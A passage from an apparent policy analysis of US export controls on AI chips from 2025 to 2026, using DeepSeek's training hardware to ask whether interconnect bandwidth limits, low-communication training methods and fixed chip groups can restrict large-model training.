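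This advantage disappears as the number of users grows. One read of the weights serves all users, but each user adds more arithmetic. For this dense model, the H20 falls behind the H800 at about 12 simultaneous users, or roughly twice as many if the GPUs compute in 8 bits. A mixture-of-experts model suits the H20 much better, because it does little arithmetic for the amount of memory it occupies. If a group of H20s held one copy of V3, arithmetic would become the limit only at about 150 tokens per step, not counting the memory reads for earlier text.

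An H20 can still train a model, and its links would rarely slow it down. In the training example, NVLink traffic takes less than 2% of the H20's time. To match the arithmetic of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, a company would need about 13,700 H20s. With one 400 Gbps network card per GPU, that cluster would also have 6.7 times the InfiniBand capacity of the H800 cluster for the same amount of work. The obstacle would be the cost of buying, housing and powering so many GPUs. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had 30,000 H20s, which together can do about as much arithmetic as 4,500 H800s.

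### April 2025: memory and links

The US government closed the gap for the H20 by letter, as it had first restricted the A100. Nvidia disclosed in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that officials had told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use.

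This requirement restored the limit on link speed that BIS had dropped 18 months earlier and added one on memory speed, which the 2022 rule had deliberately left out of its bandwidth sum. Unlike the published rules, it used an existing chip as its threshold instead of a number. Read literally, "or" covers a chip that matches the H20 in only one of the two kinds of bandwidth, so a manufacturer would have to reduce both to avoid the requirement. The H800's NVLink and memory are both slower than the H20's, so the letter's wording would not have covered the H800, but the 2023 rule already did.

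In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had assured it that it would grant licences for the H20.

### January 2026: a ceiling for the H200

The next rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, loosened the controls. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so BIS no longer starts from a refusal when it weighs an application. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

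The H200 has the same computing speed and NVLink as the H100 but more memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, exceed both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits.

The H200 has the same computing speed as the H800, 2.25 times its NVLink bandwidth and about 1.4 times its memory bandwidth. BIS had thus become willing to consider licences for a chip at least as good as the H800 in all three respects.

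The rule does not limit the speed of a chip's links, but exporters must report the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", and an independent American laboratory must check the figure on a sample before shipment. The rule defines this bandwidth as the sum over all inputs and outputs in both directions, which closely resembles the transfer rate in the 2022 test. It also prevents manufacturers from hiding memory traffic, because any bandwidth to memory chips that the exporter does not count as interconnect must be counted in the memory total.

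BIS also limited quantity. The total TPP of a chip model shipped to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. These conditions would exclude the H800 even though it is well inside both technical limits, because Nvidia made it for China and its quota, with no American sales, would be zero.

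The licences may have made little difference in practice. According to Singh's Business Standard article *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which draws on a Nikkei Asia report, Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese chip market by November 2026.

### November 2026: adding up the chips in a data centre

These measures all cover the export of chips, but a Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. A commenter had warned BIS about this by 2023, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. BIS later issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

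The 2026 rule adds up the TPP of all the chips to which a data centre gives certain customers access, whereas the 2023 rule rates each chip separately. An exporter needs a licence to send restricted chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show. Its stated concern is computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models.

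Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP gives about 760 chips. TechCrunch put the number at about 750 H100s or H200s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. At the threshold, 758 H800s working as efficiently as DeepSeek's would take about 146 days to pre-train V3, compared with 54 days on the original cluster. The limit would have delayed a model of V3's size by about three months. Frontier models in 2026 presumably need much more computing power, so the same limit would delay them longer.

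The rule sets no bandwidth threshold, but connections between sites affect the count. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the 12 million applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which are connected so that they share resources and work as a whole. A developer that split one training run between two sites would have to connect them, so they would probably count as one, whereas copies of a finished model could run at unconnected sites.

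Only chips in the restricted classes and products that contain them count towards the total. The H20's TPP and density place it outside those classes, so it apparently would not count, although exporting it to China still requires a licence under the April 2025 letter.

BIS may still change the threshold. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), published by the law firm Holland & Knight on 1 December, still gives the figure as 12 million.

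### What DeepSeek used after V3

For V3, DeepSeek reported the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours. It does not seem to have published an equally detailed account for V4, and the main claim about V4's hardware comes from outside the company.

Barik, writing in The Indian Express in November 2026, describes research by a group called Unemployment Labs on models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The researchers found numerical fingerprints in the models that are consistent with training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that his research had found that the same four companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Both articles probably describe the same work, so they shouldn't count as separate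 evidence.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Barik does not explain how the fingerprints arise. They may come from rounding, since training with Blackwell's 4-bit formats might leave a pattern in the finished weights. But software on other chips can imitate the same rounding, though more slowly, so a pattern consistent with Blackwell doesn't rule out another origin. The claim would be stronger if other researchers tested the method on models whose training hardware is known.

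Barik also notes that the findings do not establish how or where the companies obtained access. Renting and smuggling are both plausible routes. According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates, according to Barik, that about two million advanced AI chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through arrangements that concealed their destination. These figures show that DeepSeek could have gained access to Blackwell chips, but they do not establish that it did.

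Even if V4 ran on Blackwell chips, that would not by itself prove a violation. Before November 2026 Chinese companies openly rented computing power in Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable". But if V4 did run on Blackwell chips, it would be a poor guide to what a developer can do with slow links, because a Blackwell chip's NVLink is 4.5 times as fast as the H800's.

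The report about V5 is even weaker evidence, because it concerns a plan. According to Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, DeepSeek intends to train V5 in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It could still use Nvidia chips for part of the work, or change course before then. Huawei and SiliconFlow have shown that an earlier Huawei system can run DeepSeek's R1 for users, but that is a different task from training a new model.

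The move would also require DeepSeek to replace much of its software, because Huawei's chips cannot directly run the CUDA and PTX code it wrote for Nvidia's. Singh adds that other large Chinese technology companies still rely on CUDA for most of their training.

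## Whether slower links can keep a chip from being used for training

### The case for a bandwidth limit

The best argument for limiting links is that training a model depends on them more than running it for users does. Training is one calculation that thousands of GPUs have to finish together, whereas a company can serve more users by running more copies of the model, each on a few GPUs. If a government slows the links enough, a buyer should still be able to run models but not train large ones, however many chips it owns, so ordinary trade in chips could continue.

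A limit built into the chip would also need little enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which classifies ways to regulate AI through hardware, points out that export controls work only if buyers can't combine many weaker chips, and that nothing in the controls prevents this. Slow links would make combining chips less useful without anyone inspecting data centres.

Slower links would also matter more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will start to limit training at about 20,000 trillion trillion operations, more than 5,000 times what V3 took. Much larger batches might raise that threshold. Slower links would lower it, affecting the largest runs first.

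### Why the H800's limit did so little

The H800 was only a weak test of whether slower links can keep a chip from being used for training. Nvidia met the 2022 rule by slowing only NVLink, but the bottleneck in V3's training was the network cards, which an H800 can use as well as an H100 can. Nvidia therefore slowed a link that had spare capacity.

The limit was also mild. Training a dense model of 405 billion parameters would take an estimated 12% longer, which a buyer could offset with about 12% more GPUs.

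Developers also had time to adapt to the H800's fixed link speed. Nvidia had settled that speed by March 2023, 21 months before DeepSeek released V3. In that time, DeepSeek could choose a model that fit into memory without tensor parallelism, the method that uses NVLink most.

The assumption that inference needs few chips has become less true. V3 doesn't fit in one node, and DeepSeek spread it over 144 H800s to generate answers. Serving a large mixture-of-experts (MoE) model requires the same kind of exchange between experts as training it, so a bandwidth limit strict enough to prevent training would also degrade the service.

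Training now includes a lot of inference, because reinforcement learning needs many answers from the model. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating them a critical bottleneck. GPUs can run separate copies of the model to generate answers, so slow links would delay only the weight updates and the delivery of new weights to the copies. Being able to generate answers despite slow links mattered little for DeepSeek's early models, since R1's additional training took only about 6% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training. It matters more for a company that uses a larger share of its computing for reinforcement learning.

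### Links ten times slower

A stricter limit on link speed would have been a better test. Suppose a GPU spends 10 milliseconds computing and the same 10 milliseconds sending data in each training step. If every link were ten times slower, the step would take 100 milliseconds because sending the data would take that long, and the GPU would have nothing to compute for 90% of the step.

DeepSeek put V3's ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. If every link inside and between nodes had run at a tenth of its speed, the same run would have taken about 540 days instead of 54. DeepSeek could have kept to 54 days by using about 20,000 GPUs instead of 2,048, at ten times the cost, or about $53 million at the rental price it assumed. A deep bandwidth limit therefore makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it for a developer with enough money.

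But no developer would leave the model unchanged. A developer could spread each layer's experts over fewer GPUs, which reduces the traffic between nodes but makes the pipeline longer, or give up the MoE design. The table compares V3 with a dense model of 72 billion parameters trained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, and shows the effect on inference.

| Work on H800s | Normal links | Every link ten times slower |
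|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3, unchanged | 2.7 million GPU-hours | about 27 million GPU-hours |
| Pre-training a dense 72B model | about 3.7 million GPU-hours | about 4.1 million GPU-hours |
| Writing answers with V3, ceiling for one user | 67 tokens per second | 7 tokens per second |
| Writing answers with a dense 405B model on one node, 32 users | 50 tokens per second each | 25 tokens per second each |

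The figures for the 72B model assume 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and GPUs that compute at about half their 16-bit peak. Forty GPUs form a pipeline, each holding two layers. For each token, a GPU computes for about 20 microseconds and sends 33 KB to its neighbours, which takes 7 microseconds even at 5 GB/s, a tenth of the speed of an InfiniBand card. The GPUs can transfer all of this data while they compute. They lose about 13% to idle time at the start and end of each batch, whatever the speed of the links. Summing gradients across the copies of the model adds about 1% with normal links and 12% with slow ones.

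A tenfold cut in interconnect bandwidth would therefore have slowed an MoE model about equally in training and inference, and barely affected the training of a medium-sized dense model, so it would not have restricted training while leaving the chip useful for inference.

The 72B model would still probably have been clearly worse than V3, as Llama 3 70B was. A strict limit on interconnect bandwidth in 2023 could therefore have kept DeepSeek from achieving much of what made V3 good, but it would also have made the chips poor at serving MoE models.

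### Training with little communication

Developers can also change how often GPUs exchange data. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced before V3 came out. It works in rounds:

1. Several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and train it on different text.
2. After a fixed number of steps, each group calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
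3. The groups average these movements and use the average as if it were a gradient, in a second optimizer that updates the shared weights.
4. Every group continues from the new weights.

If the groups exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, the traffic between them falls by a factor of 100, but the data in each exchange still arrives all at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

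Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also removes the need for groups to wait for one another. In tests, eight groups each sent one of 24 fragments per step to a central program, which merged whatever had arrived. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. A dense model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. An MoE model with 2.8 billion active parameters averaged 67.9, compared with 68.4. Both differences are small, but the largest MoE model tested had 3.8 billion active parameters, about a tenth of V3's.

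*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that gives a rougher idea of how much model quality is lost when nodes exchange data less often. Two nodes that exchanged data every 128 steps reached a perplexity of 35.35, compared with 34.13 for standard training (lower is better). Exchanging data every 512 steps raised perplexity to 36.37. With four nodes, however, exchanging data every 128 steps did better than standard training, at 33.33 compared with 34.12, so part of these differences is probably noise.

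In the largest test so far, volunteers trained a dense model with 72 billion parameters over the public internet, using about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A blockchain system rewarded them for useful work. They used SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), and exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 weight changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the message 146 times smaller than sending all the changes at 32 bits each. Participants kept the changes they had not sent and added them to later updates.

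An update of the whole model therefore takes up about 2 GB instead of 288 GB. A group of 16 H800s, roughly the smallest that could hold the model and its training data structures, would take about ten minutes to compute 30 steps. Sending 2 GB in that time requires 3.4 MB/s, about 1/15,000 of an InfiniBand card's speed. An ordinary office internet connection can manage that, although each group also has to download the others' updates.

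| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Where trained | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

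The three models used different training data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the slow links, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 also came out in 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest standard. Still, the result is far better than those of earlier models trained over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and scored 32.7 on MMLU.

These methods only partly ease a deeper limit, because they reduce traffic between groups but not within them. Each of Google's groups was a conventional cluster, and each Covenant-72B participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which shared the model over fast links. In the dense example above, DiLoCo would remove most of the 12% slowdown caused by slow gradient sums. It would not help V3, whose heaviest traffic passes between the 64 GPUs that share a layer's experts.

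The other reservation is scale, since training Covenant-72B used about an eighth as much computation as training V3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest earlier models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. Covenant-72B used perhaps 1.6 times as much as the largest of them, so it did little to close that gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

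A few large data centres working together are a more serious possibility. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from volunteer projects, and notes that companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one site. American companies have reasons to improve the technique. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that electricity is scarce at any single site, and disputes the common view that a large run needs one continuous site. Google's researchers were mainly interested in hardware failures. In their simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58% under conventional training. A government that relied on slow links to limit training would therefore be working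 against methods that its own companies want to improve.

### Selling chips in fixed groups

One alternative is to allow fast links only within a small group of chips. In the 2023 rule that ended H800 sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on exempting chips with this restriction. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with each other but exchange data with anything outside the group at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device could prove its membership to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in a tamper-proof part of the chip. The exemption was meant to allow small and medium-sized training runs while preventing the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. A 2024 working paper from RAND, an American research institute, studied the idea under the name "fixed set".

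Limiting a group of 256 GPUs to 1 GB/s of outside bandwidth would fix three weaknesses of the H800's limit. It would cover every route out of the group, including network cards. It would also be far stricter, since the 256 GPUs would normally have a combined InfiniBand capacity of 12,800 GB/s. That is a cut by a factor of nearly 13,000, compared with 2.25 for the H800's NVLink. And it would barely affect most inference, because the 144 GPUs that DeepSeek used for writing answers would fit into one group.

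Pre-training V3 on a single group of 256 H800s would take about 430 days at the efficiency DeepSeek reported, so a Chinese company with several groups would want to connect them. Low-communication training suits that arrangement because it needs the fast links within each group but can tolerate the slow ones between groups.

V3's 671 billion weights take up 2.7 TB at four bytes each. Sending them at 1 GB/s takes 45 minutes, so they couldn't be sent every few minutes. The compression used for Covenant-72B would shrink an update to about 18 GB, which takes 18 seconds to send. Eight groups with 2,048 GPUs in total would need about ten minutes for 30 training steps, so on paper the 1 GB/s limit would hardly slow them. Memory would also suffice, since each of the 256 GPUs in a group would hold about 42 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer statistics.

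Nobody has trained a model like V3 this way, and the method might lose more quality at that size. It also gets harder with more groups. Google's tests used 8 groups in most experiments and never more than 16, whereas a run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 390 groups of 256. A fixed group could therefore hinder the largest runs even if it didn't prevent one of V3's size.

Reinforcement learning remains a weakness of limiting link speed. R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, trained for 198 hours on 512 H800s, so one group of 256 could have done the same work in about 16 days. Splitting the run between groups would be harder because each training step took a little over a minute, while sending a full copy of the new weights to another group would take 11 minutes, even at one byte per weight. The developer would have to compress the updates or let the other groups generate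 answers with slightly outdated weights.

The size of the group is also hard to set, because every increase that lets it serve larger models makes it more useful for training. Eight GPUs would be too few to serve V3 at all, and models with more experts need larger groups. BIS's figure of 256 was only an example, and any fixed number would have to rise as models grew.

Enforcement is a further problem, and BIS asked specifically for designs that would be hard to circumvent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists limits in firmware or dedicated circuits as options but warns that it is hard to detect when a developer has split a large job into pieces that look separate. It expects fixed groups to bring modest benefits in the near term but calls their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable" because distributed training keeps improving. It recommends combining them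 with a limit on total computing over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that secure devices attached to chips could detect and block distributed training, but these devices would first have to be in wide use.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* presents fixed groups as one possible feature of certified secure chips, alongside ways to check a chip's location and to meter its use. The proposal would keep current export controls in place and expand them only for less secure chips. Under such a scheme, the US government wouldn't depend on the link limit alone.

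### Two readings of DeepSeek's result

V3 supports the view that the bandwidth limit failed, since it performed about as well as GPT-4o after less than two months of training on 2,048 H800s. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee that investigated DeepSeek, argued that near-frontier results on H800s undermined the purpose of the rule. BIS had dropped the bandwidth condition before V3 existed, because chips outside the controls were "nearly comparable" for training. Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that designing the model and the hardware setup together can help smaller teams compete on more equal terms.

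A stronger version of this view is that the limit made DeepSeek more efficient. A company short of bandwidth plausibly works harder to save it. The best case for this is Ben Thompson's argument that a company with plenty of H100s would not have bothered with many of V3's techniques. But most of those techniques also help on H100s, as does the MoE design that gave V3 its biggest saving. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could soon use any efficiency gains the rule prompted.

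The opposing view is that the controls worked by making chips scarce. DeepSeek's engineers blamed policy and regulation for the small size of their cluster, and its founder called the ban on advanced chips the company's main problem. On this view, V3 shows what a skilled team can do with a small cluster, but the controls still kept DeepSeek from training larger models and running more experiments.

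*The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), applies this reasoning to the H20, which has fast links but little computing power. Three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. IFP said the order was more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest cluster, and expected it to greatly increase Chinese firms' ability to develop frontier models. The comparison seems to count chips, and an H20 has only 15% of an H100's computing power, so the order is equivalent to about 195,000 H100s. That is still 95 times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, which supports IFP's point that weak chips matter when a country can buy enough of them.

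The evidence for scarcity has little bearing on whether the bandwidth limit worked, though. The 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell H800s. Chips became scarce because of the ban on the A100 and H100 and the 2023 rule that ended H800 sales. Someone can therefore believe both that the bandwidth limit failed and that controls on computing power held DeepSeek back.

Moolenaar's committee seems to hold a position of this kind. In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed an export threshold that would change with each generation of chips and hold China's total computing power to 10% of the American level. The threshold would still be based on each chip's interconnect speed, along with its processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth.
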